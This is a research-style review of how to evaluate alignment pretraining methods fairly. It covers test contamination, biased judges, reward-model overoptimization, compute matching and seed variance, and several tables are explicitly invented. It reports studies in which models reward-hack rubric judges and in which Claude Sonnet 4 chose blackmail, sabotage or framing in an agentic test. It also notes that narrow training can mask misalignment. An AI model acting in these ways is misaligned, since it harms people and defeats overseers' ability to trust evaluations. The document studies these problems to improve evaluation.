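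A model can raise its precision by saying less, which is easiest to detect in long answers. If precision rises while the number of true claims falls, and neither of the other tests improves, the model has probably just become briefer or vaguer. Asking every model for ten claims about each subject would remove most of this advantage, although a base model would have to be prompted with the start of a numbered list.

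Post-training can change these results. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Post-training could therefore undo an improvement in calibration that a new objective gives a base model. These tests, like those for toxicity, need repeating after all the models have had the same post-training.

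## Keeping the test separate from the training signal

Several results so far come from tests that overlapped with training. For example, Korbak and colleagues graded their models with the same scorers that had labelled the training text, and GPT-OSS-120B supplied both the training rewards and the test grades for two of the main Self-Improving Pretraining runs. Such overlap makes a comparison unfair because it helps some methods more than others. Standard pretraining usually gains the least from this overlap because it uses no scorer, safety prompts or synthetic text.

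### Test text in the corpus

If a corpus contains sentences from the test, the effect depends on the objective. When a filter keeps a quarter of the documents and repeats them four times, the model trains on each surviving test sentence four times, while the baseline trains on it once. This artificially lowers the filtered model's general loss. If the flagged text includes abusive test sentences, unlikelihood training and gradient ascent lower the probability of those exact sentences, so the loss on them exaggerates how well the model avoids other abuse. Methods that add synthetic text can also introduce test questions, because the model that generates the text may have learned the benchmark.

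Developers usually look for test items in training data by searching for shared strings of words, which misses rewordings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for *soft contamination*, meaning training items with the same content as a test item but different wording. They searched all the finetuning data and 1 per cent of the pretraining data for Olmo 3, an open model. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76 per cent of the problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces.

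They then finetuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark:

| Benchmark | Before | Trained half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |

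On MuSR, the unseen half improved as much as the trained half, while the related benchmark didn't improve at all. The model had apparently learned that type of problem, not individual answers. Some of the gain may come from the training answers, which included reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. Gains aren't always so narrow, and training on reworded MBPP problems raised the related benchmark from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent. Still, holding out half of a benchmark only weakly separates the test from training, and the textbook questions in *Alignment Pretraining* are held out in much the same way.

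A better check covers both wording and meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact shared passages, near-duplicates and equivalent content. Researchers should also hold out whole forums or code repositories, because *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that samples from one source often end up on both sides of a split. Teams that pretrain their own models can do both, but outsiders usually can't, and Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most models have no public figures on the overlap between training and test data.

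### Prompts and settings chosen on the test

Prompts shared between training and testing mainly help methods that add examples of good behaviour, such as refusal dialogues or stories about AI systems in dilemmas. They also help reward-based methods, which train on particular prefixes.

The clearest evidence comes from finetuning, not pretraining. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked at Anthropic with a test in which an AI agent can reach its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the misaligned action 22 per cent of the time. They finetuned it on different datasets:

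| Finetuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also explains its ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two datasets look equally good on this test, but training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit, which covers a much wider range of behaviour. The model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category. In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, so the model couldn't pass the test by copying a scene from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

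They had tried many datasets against the blackmail and sabotage scenarios, which had partly become a development set, so the audit is the better evidence. The result may not carry over to pretraining, because a few million tokens at the end of training could fit a test more narrowly than documents spread through a whole corpus. The result is a good reason to run separate audits on pretraining methods, but it doesn't show that those methods would fail them.

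Tuning settings on the reported score leaks information about the test more slowly, and methods with many settings gain the most from such tuning. Filters can also use a benchmark directly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selects pretraining text for its similarity to benchmark examples and by default keeps the top 10 per cent of tokens.

Tuning can inflate a judge's apparent accuracy too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge prompt agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54 repositories. If the 15 were part of the 54 and all counted equally, agreement on the other 39 was about 41 per cent.

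The remedy is to choose settings with one set of prompts and one judge, then report results from a different set and a different judge. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) changed only the judge, using a Gemma model for the first stage and Claude Opus 4.8 for the final scores. Claude rescored the same responses, so a dataset that did well because of a lucky batch of samples kept some of that advantage. Sampling new responses for the final test would remove it.

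### Optimising against an imperfect scorer

Reusing the training scorer is a legitimate way to test whether training met its objective. If a model trained to avoid text that Detoxify flags still produces as much of it in new samples, the training failed, and we don't need a second scorer to show that. The same scorer is misleading as a test of whether behaviour improved, because it repeats the mistakes it made during training. Testing with it therefore gives every objective that uses a scorer in training an advantage over standard pretraining.

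Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Human ratings were too expensive to collect throughout training, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

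One way of optimising was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. With both, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

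Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the scorer's flaws reduce that benefit. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is 0.74 for the best of 6 answers and peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 147. For the best of 22,000 it falls to 0.75, about the same as for the best of 6, despite using thousands of times more answers.

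Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more labelled data gave better gold scores. But the gold scores came from another model, which had the same architecture as the proxies and produced the labels they learned from. A scorer that learns from inconsistent human ratings could go wrong sooner.

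Random errors can't easily explain the fall. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. In the simplest case, with independent, normally distributed quality and noise, a fixed share of any gain in the score is real:

real share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

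If the two variances are equal, half of each gain is real. This kind of noise makes progress slower than it looks, but more optimisation still helps. True quality falls only if the scorer has errors that optimisation can exploit, such as a preference for long answers.

Pretraining objectives apply very different amounts of this pressure. In the 2023 toxicity run, about 5 per cent of sentences reportedly received the "good" tag. Selecting the safest 5 per cent gives a KL divergence of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, roughly the same as taking the best of 54 samples. Keeping the better half of documents is roughly equivalent to taking the best of 4. Reward-weighted regression with weights between 0.37 and 1 applies even less pressure. These comparisons are rough, because Gao and colleagues found that different methods can optimise by different amounts at the same KL.

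Using the same scorer for training and testing would probably favour Self-Improving Pretraining most, because repeated training on its own winning continuations can move the model towards text that no corpus contains. Using DPO doesn't prevent this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods, which have no separate reward model.

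### What independent judges found in 2026

Recent experiments have replaced the synthetic gold model with stronger language models from other companies. These experiments are all about reinforcement learning in post-training, where a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria for that prompt, called a rubric.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers to questions from a different dataset. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72 per cent. Consistently stricter grading by Claude could explain the gap between the scores, but not why one fell while the other rose.

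A better training judge greatly reduces reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the share of criteria newly satisfied according to the training judge that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical prompts, this share grew from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. This is mildly reassuring about Self-Improving Pretraining, which also used GPT-OSS-120B as its judge, although its tasks and prompts were different.

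Changing the judge is not enough if the new judge uses the same flawed rubrics. With the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of three judges preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8 per cent of medical prompts. Without them, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9 per cent concerned errors or things to avoid. An independent test of a pretraining method therefore needs its own definition of good behaviour as well as its own judge.

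Researchers can look for such flaws before training. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers and deleted the content that a criterion required, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0 per cent of the criteria it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8 per cent. Researchers could test a toxicity scorer in the same way. If removing the insult from a sentence barely changes the score, the scorer is reacting to something else.

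### Judges related to the model

A judge can favour a model without having supplied any rewards. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers, with the names hidden. They compared ranks for the same answer:

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

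Every model ranked its own answers too high, by 1.22 places on average. This figure compares two rankings of the same answer, so the answer's quality cancels out. The bias may come from learned errors rather than from style. A model that has learned a false medical claim may both write it and mark it correct, which makes self-grading especially risky for factuality.

The preference can extend to other models in the judge's family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open-weight models, with no judge grading its own text. Judges supported candidates from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. A simpler calculation, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, wrongly put the bias at 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, mostly because Qwen wrote better answers and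 Yi wrote worse ones. The corrected figure was 7.6 points for both.

Pretraining methods that use synthetic text face a less obvious version of this problem. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) finetuned base models on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the results. They measured how much judges favoured their own students, with a score that would be 20 per cent if each student won 60 per cent of comparisons according to its own teacher and 40 per cent according to the other teacher. The score averaged 24 to 28 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini, but was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The bias was larger for smaller students and for larger shares of synthetic data, both of which are common in pretraining experiments.

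*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) detected no family preference in any of three model families. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, while a Qwen judge was harsher on its own. The size of the effect evidently depends on the models and the task, so a correction from one study can't be applied to another.

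Rewriting documents, adding synthetic ones and learning from a judge's rewards can all benefit from a related final judge, because they bring the model's writing closer to the judge's. Filtering benefits less, since it only selects existing text. The simplest safeguard is to use a final judge from a model family that neither wrote training text nor gave rewards. If that isn't possible, several judges can grade every model. For example, if a new method beats the baseline in 70 per cent of comparisons under the related judge but 62 per cent under unrelated judges, 62 per cent is the safer estimate.

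### Practice with the test's format

Models can also score higher on a test after practising similar tasks, even if they never see its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) don't regard this as cheating, but they show how much it can distort comparisons in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Among 56 base models, those trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computation. When the researchers finetuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems, they found no significant difference between the older and newer models.

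The newer models' original lead probably didn't come from memorising test questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no clear advantage when the test compared the probabilities they gave to different answers, but they did have one when the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

Of the methods compared here, those that add dialogues, questions or worked explanations to the corpus gain most from this effect. Giving every model the same preparation removes that advantage, as long as they all get enough. For cases where no practice data exists, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning on the test task itself, and reports that this makes rankings on related benchmarks agree better.

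This preparation should be done on a separate copy of each model, used only for ability tests. Finetuning on harmless mathematics problems weakened refusals in the Safety Pretraining experiment, so a prepared copy no longer shows how the original behaves. The ability tests also measure how capable a model is after practice rather than as released.

### Two scorers and two prompt sets

A small experiment with two scorers and two sets of prompts can separate real improvement from most of these effects. For toxicity, scorer A would be the classifier that labelled the corpus, and scorer B would be an unrelated guard model with a different written definition of abuse. The old prompts would be those the team used in training or to choose its settings, and the new prompts would come from sources the team has never used. Each model would generate 1,000 continuations for each set of prompts, and both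 scorers would grade all of them.

Here are invented results for four methods, showing the share of continuations flagged as toxic:

| Model | A, old prompts | A, new prompts | B, old prompts | B, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 10% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Method P | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Method Q | 2% | 2% | 7% | 7% |
| Method R | 2% | 8% | 2% | 6% |
| Method S | 2% | 8% | 7% | 8% |

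In the first column, all four methods look equally good. P has really improved, because its toxicity falls by a similar amount on every test. Q has learned to avoid what A flags, even on new prompts, but B flags almost as much abuse as before. R has improved on the old prompts under both scorers, but little of that improvement carries over to new ones. S has improved only when A scores the old prompts.

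The last column is the best single estimate of improvement, and the other three help explain it. The baseline needs a score in every column because some scorers are stricter than others and some prompts are harder. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, for example, the model late in training scored 98 per cent on the training prompts with the training judge, about 68 per cent on new prompts with the same judge, and 28 per cent on new prompts with Claude. The first drop may mean the model had fitted the training prompts, or just that the new questions were harder. Scores for the untrained model in all three conditions would help distinguish these explanations.

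False alarms by B could also produce Q's pattern, so people should read a sample of the texts on which A and B disagree, without knowing which model wrote each one.

The two scorers must also make different mistakes. Detoxify and Perspective would be a poor pair because both reflect Jigsaw's labels. For code, a team could filter the corpus with a static analyser and test the models with CWEval's attacks. For factuality, it could train with a language-model judge and test with FACTOR, which needs no judge.

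## Equal budgets and run-to-run variation

A method can score higher than its rivals only because it had more text, computation or tuning. It can also score higher by luck, because two runs of the same method with different seeds give different scores. Researchers can address unequal resources by giving every method the same budget, and luck by repeating runs. But they have to choose which budget to hold equal, and that choice can change which method scores best.

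### What researchers can hold equal

| Held equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Training tokens | Repetition of text, computation per token, labelling |
| Distinct text | How many times each model reads it |
| Training compute | Labelling, rewriting and judging |
| Total compute | Training time, tuning |
| Tuning trials | How many settings those trials have to cover |

Every method in the 2023 experiment used the same number of training tokens. The filtered models were reportedly trained on a quarter of the documents, repeated about four times each, so the baseline had roughly four times as much distinct text. Whether that is fair depends on how much text a developer has. A developer with plenty of text could filter a corpus four times as large without repeating documents. If text is scarce, repetition is a drawback of filtering, and the comparison should include it.

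Repeating text may do little harm. Muennighoff and colleagues, cited in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026), found that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text. On that evidence, repetition explains little of the filtered models' large KL penalty. The loss of whole kinds of text probably explains more.

Comparing methods at equal training time can also change which one wins. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training on machines that are far apart, in which copies of a model exchange only a small part of their parameters. In a simulation with 134 million parameters, 2.7 billion tokens and eight copies, standard synchronised training reached a loss of 3.17 and SPICE reached 3.19. When both methods instead ran for the same amount of time on eight GPUs in one machine, with connections capped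 at one gigabit per second, SPICE processed more text and reached a 6 per cent lower loss.

### Added compute and matched compute

Stern and colleagues tested one method, pre-pretraining, under two budgets. The model first trains briefly on synthetic data that isn't language, such as long sequences of nested brackets, and then on ordinary text. Supporters of the method hope that the brackets teach the model to track structure over long distances. Pre-pretraining raises the same budget question as any method with an extra step, though it isn't an alignment method.

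In the first set of experiments, models with 336 million parameters trained on a fixed amount of ordinary text, either alone or after an additional phase of training on synthetic data. The synthetic phase reduced held-out loss when there were 50 or 100 million tokens of ordinary text. With 1 billion tokens, the gain disappeared, at least with the best of the three ways of setting the model's starting weights.

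In the second set, total compute was equal, so the synthetic phase took between 1 and 10 per cent of the budget from ordinary text. Training with this phase never beat ordinary training on held-out loss. This was true when text was plentiful, when an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens, and even when there were only 100 million tokens of distinct text and the baseline could only use its remaining compute to repeat them.

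These results are consistent, because synthetic data can teach a model something useful while the same compute spent on ordinary text teaches it more. Researchers who ran only the first set of experiments would have recommended the method, but they might have concluded from the second set alone that it teaches nothing.

### When labelling costs 10 per cent

Filtering, tagging and weighting all need labels, and a comparison at equal training compute leaves out the compute used to produce them. Suppose a model trains on 3.32 billion tokens, as in the 2023 experiment, and labelling the corpus uses a further 10 per cent of the training compute. To match the total, the baseline should train on 10 per cent more text, or 3.65 billion tokens.

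The table uses invented scores and assumes that general loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Training the baseline once on the original budget takes 100 units of compute.

| Comparison | Model | Compute | General loss | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal training compute | Baseline | 100 | 3.000 | 0.020 |
| Equal training compute | New method | 110 | 2.990 | 0.003 |
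| Equal total compute | Baseline | 110 | 2.986 | 0.020 |
| Equal total compute | New method | 110 | 2.990 | 0.003 |

At equal training compute, the new method does better on both loss and misalignment, and seems to have no alignment tax. At equal total compute, the baseline has the lower loss, and both models are on the Pareto frontier. The misalignment scores stay the same because extra next-token training brings the baseline's output closer to the frequencies in the corpus, including the frequency of insults. Matching compute therefore matters most for claims about general ability.

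In this example, the two losses are equal when labelling costs about 7 per cent. If a developer used the labels for two training runs, each run's share of the cost would be 5 per cent, and the new method would again have the lower loss. The 2023 toxicity labels cost about a third as much as a training run, and by the same formula the baseline's loss would fall to 2.957. Five objectives shared those labels, but a developer who wanted only one model would have to pay for the full set of labels.

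Rewriting text can take more computation than labelling it. In the Safety Pretraining experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote training text for 1.7-billion-parameter models. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation per parameter as training on one, so writing each new token took about 1.6 times as much computation as training on it once. The larger model used further computation to read the original documents.

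The baseline's extra compute should go where it helps most, which isn't always longer training. In their matched experiments with up to 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, Stern and colleagues searched for the best model size separately for every method and budget.

### Tuning the baseline as well as the new method

The same researchers also found that one neglected setting can matter more than the method being tested. They repeated an earlier pre-pretraining experiment with a 400-million-parameter model and got 5.4 per cent lower perplexity than the baseline. They then changed the scale of the random numbers used to initialise the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model). This improved the baseline by 9.0 per cent, and pre-pretraining no longer made any visible difference. The original comparison had clearly used a weak baseline, although pre-pretraining might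 still have helped somewhat if they had retuned the amount of synthetic data for the new initialisation.

The inventors of a method may also tune it better because they understand it better, as Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*. Their paper compared three optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Lion's creators had reported that it beat AdamW, the usual choice. Sophia's creators had found that Sophia beat both, and that AdamW was slightly better than Lion.

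Schlotthauer and colleagues searched 365 combinations of settings for each optimiser on small models, then used the best settings to train models with 2.7 billion parameters. The results were close. Sophia had the lowest loss, Lion needed the least GPU time and AdamW did best on benchmarks.

An equal number of trials doesn't guarantee equal tuning. In the added-compute experiments on pre-pretraining, each search had at most 30 trials, but the baseline had four settings to tune and the two-phase methods had eight, so 30 trials covered the baseline's settings much more thoroughly. The researchers partly made up for this by searching twice for the two-phase methods, once with each of two optimisers for the synthetic phase.

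The largest body of evidence on tuning comes from control tasks, not language models. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) used recorded examples to train ten algorithms to move simulated robots, navigate mazes or play Atari games. A full search used about 200 trials for each pair of algorithm and dataset.

On the robot and maze tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A plausible reason is that small late improvements can reorder algorithms with similar scores. On the Atari games, the rankings became fairly stable within 10 to 25 trials, while the scores kept rising.

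A team that stops tuning when its own method's score levels off may therefore have a good model but an unreliable comparison. The trial counts themselves shouldn't be applied to language models, which have different settings and train much more smoothly.

Omi and colleagues also found that changing settings caused more variation than changing seeds in 92 per cent of combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of settings, however, the two effects were about equal. For a comparison of pretraining objectives, this suggests tuning every method first and then repeating the best settings with new seeds, because repeating an untuned baseline would only measure a poor result more precisely.

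### Sampling error in the 2023 toxicity scores

The average toxicity scores in the 2023 experiment were 0.0141 for standard pretraining and 0.0011 for conditional training, each from 4,096 samples. A different set of samples from the same models would have given slightly different averages. For scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of m, the standard error has an upper limit:

standard error ≤ √(m × (1 − m) / number of samples)

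The standard error reaches this limit when every score is either 0 or 1, and intermediate scores make it smaller. The limit is 0.0018 for standard pretraining and 0.0005 for conditional training. The averages differ by 0.0130, with a standard error of at most 0.0019. That gap is almost seven standard errors, which is too large for sampling to explain.

The size of the reduction is less certain than the fact that there was one. Raising the lower average by 0.0005 would make the thirteenfold drop about ninefold, and lowering it by the same amount would make it about 24-fold.

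Smaller differences are less certain. On private data, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for switching to it halfway through. If no sample had more than one private item per ten characters, the standard error of that difference could be as high as 0.0003, more than half the difference. The real error is probably smaller because most texts with private data contain only an item or two, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm that.

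All these errors are for one trained model of each kind. Four million samples from the same two models would make the averages almost exact but would not show what a second training run would produce. A new seed changes the starting weights and the order of the data, and only repeated training can measure the effect.

### How much repeated runs differ

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured this effect after they had already drawn conclusions from single runs. They were finetuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. They repeated one configuration with three seeds and tested each model on the same 1,000 questions:

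| Seed | Average score | Answers not in the requested form |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% |

The scores had a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. The sampling margin for a test of this size is only ±3.4 points. Every data or training effect the researchers had measured was smaller than the 7.7-point range, and they withdrew five conclusions.

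Some measures were noisier than others. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words. The second model's accuracy was low partly because it failed to give answers in the requested form.

With run-to-run standard deviation σ, the number of runs per method needed to detect a true difference Δ is roughly:

runs per method = 21 × (σ/Δ)²

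With σ = 4.4, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs of each version to have a 90 per cent chance of confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would have needed about 40 runs of each to confirm an effect of 3.2 points with the same probability.

The formula requires more runs to detect a small gap in toxicity than a large one. Suppose the score's standard deviation between seeds were 0.002. This figure is invented, since the 2023 paper reports no repeated pretraining runs. One run per method would then be enough to detect the gap of 0.013 between standard pretraining and conditional training, but detecting a gap of 0.002 between two good methods would take 21 runs per method.

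Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ. For the Greek model, the 95 per cent interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. If the methods vary by similar amounts, pooling three runs from each of six methods would narrow the interval to between 0.7 and 1.7 times the estimate.

The Greek result comes from finetuning, so its standard deviation can't be applied to pretraining. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), which compares 25 pretraining datasets, provides better evidence. Its 1-billion-parameter models each had three complete runs, and for some datasets the standard deviation across runs was as high as 2 accuracy points on most tests. At 2 points, the difference between two single runs of the same method has a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

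As a rough guide, variation of this size could explain most of the GLUE differences between the 2023 private-data models, but not the reward-weighted toxicity model's 14-point deficit.

Even results from three seeds can be misleading. At the smallest compute-matched budget with plentiful text, pre-pretraining on one synthetic dataset raised an average benchmark score from 0.088 (standard deviation 0.006) to 0.108 (0.011). But a control that used 1 per cent of its compute on a different collection of ordinary web text scored 0.106, so the improvement can't be attributed to the synthetic data. The baseline runs may have scored low by chance, or almost any change of text may have helped.

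Changing the seed must also change the training run. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that the program that orders the training data had not used the seed. Three supposedly separate runs of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model had therefore all scored exactly 51.18 per cent, which made the result look stable. After the bug was fixed, three separate runs averaged 49.08 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.61, so the first result had been about two points too high.

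More samples or seeds cannot show whether the three tasks in the 2023 experiment are representative. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 10 to 15 datasets from the 57 in their robot and maze benchmark, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first in 21 to 25 per cent of the sets.

### Why single runs remain common

The usual reason for running each experiment only once is cost. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) say in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that they could afford only one run per experiment. Their method puts each document's web address in front of its text for the first 90 per cent of training. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 per cent on ten tests. Standard pretraining averaged 55.7 per cent with the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7.

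A one-point gain is small for single runs. Each test had 1,000 questions, so each average has a standard error of about half a point from sampling alone, although using the same questions for both models makes the difference between them more precise. The researchers cite a separate check in an appendix as evidence that variation between runs should be low.

The method also did better than standard pretraining at all four model sizes and on all three corpora, which makes six separate comparisons. If it had no effect, all six would favour it only once in 64 times. Repeating a comparison under different conditions can therefore replace some repeated seeds when the effect is consistent, though it can't show how much any one result would vary from run to run.

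One of those 1.6-billion-parameter runs takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, by the common estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens. That much compute is a good reason not to repeat the run many times. Magnusson and colleagues used about 820,000 H100 GPU hours for their whole set of models, but still stopped the second and third runs early at every size below 1 billion parameters.

A run from the 2023 experiment takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/600 of a 1.6-billion-parameter run. Training all six objectives on all three tasks with three seeds each would take 54 runs, but less than a tenth of the computation of one such larger run. Stern and colleagues used three seeds and extensive tuning at budgets from 1 to 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, a range that includes the budget of the 2023 runs. The computation required is no longer a convincing reason to publish single runs at 124 million parameters.

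Teams still have other incentives not to repeat runs. With a fixed budget, a team can repeat its runs, add more methods or train a larger model, and only repeats add no new result to the paper. Repeats can also remove results, as happened with the Greek model.

### From small models to large ones

Repeating low-compute runs at 124 million parameters is useful only if results from small models predict results from large ones. Magnusson and colleagues tested this for the choice of training data. They trained models of 14 sizes on each of the 25 datasets and checked how often a small model's results identified the better of two datasets, as judged by the average score of the 1-billion-parameter models. Results at 150 million parameters were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the same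 compute.

Six pretraining objectives form 15 pairs, so at the same success rate about three pairs would be in the wrong order. Most of these mistakes would probably involve methods with similar results. The researchers found it hard to tell real reversals from run-to-run noise, so some of the mistakes might be due to noise.

The 80 per cent figure may be too optimistic for the 2023 experiment. DataDecide's models trained on 100 tokens per parameter, compared with 27 in the 2023 experiment, and its 150-million-parameter runs used more than five times as much compute as the 2023 runs. Its predictions generally got worse with less compute. DataDecide also compared datasets using multiple-choice tests, so it provides no direct evidence on whether a ranking of objectives by toxicity would last.

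The choice of measure can improve how well small models predict the results of larger ones. On HumanEval and MBPP, small models solved so few programming problems that their accuracy was almost useless for predicting which dataset would be better at 1 billion parameters. When the researchers instead used the probability that the small models gave to correct answers, about 80 per cent of their predictions were right. The same change didn't help on two mathematics tests.

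A comparison of code objectives at 124 million parameters should therefore report these probabilities alongside the number of problems solved. But some objectives, such as unlikelihood training, change probabilities directly, so the probabilities could no longer predict later accuracy.

Li found a much less predictable pattern in post-training. The study trained models of several sizes on GSM8K, using supervised finetuning and four methods that learn from preferences:

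| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a reference model, went from last to first. Li calls this a complete reversal, although IPO stayed ahead of KTO.

The evidence for SimPO's lead is weaker than it appears in the table. The 7-billion-parameter models were trained with LoRA, while training updated all the weights of the smaller ones. At 3 billion parameters LoRA made little difference, but nobody tested training all the weights at 7 billion. Li fixed the seed bug only at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so the largest models had no genuine repeats.

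The results also depend on the scoring rule, and the table counts only answers in the required format. Under a more flexible rule for finding the answer, SimPO's score at 7 billion parameters falls by 4.9 points and supervised finetuning's rises by 3.9, so SimPO's lead shrinks from 9.4 points to about half a point. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO was far behind and format had little effect. The safest conclusion is that SimPO's large disadvantage at 1.5 billion parameters disappeared at 7 billion.

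Pretraining objectives may behave differently from post-training methods. For example, DETER led at all four model sizes in the medical filtering experiments. But in Li's study, the ranking at 3 billion parameters was similar to the ranking at 1.5 billion and changed only at 7 billion. Agreement between results at 124 million and 400 million parameters would be encouraging for a pretraining objective, but it couldn't rule out a reversal in a model 50 times larger.
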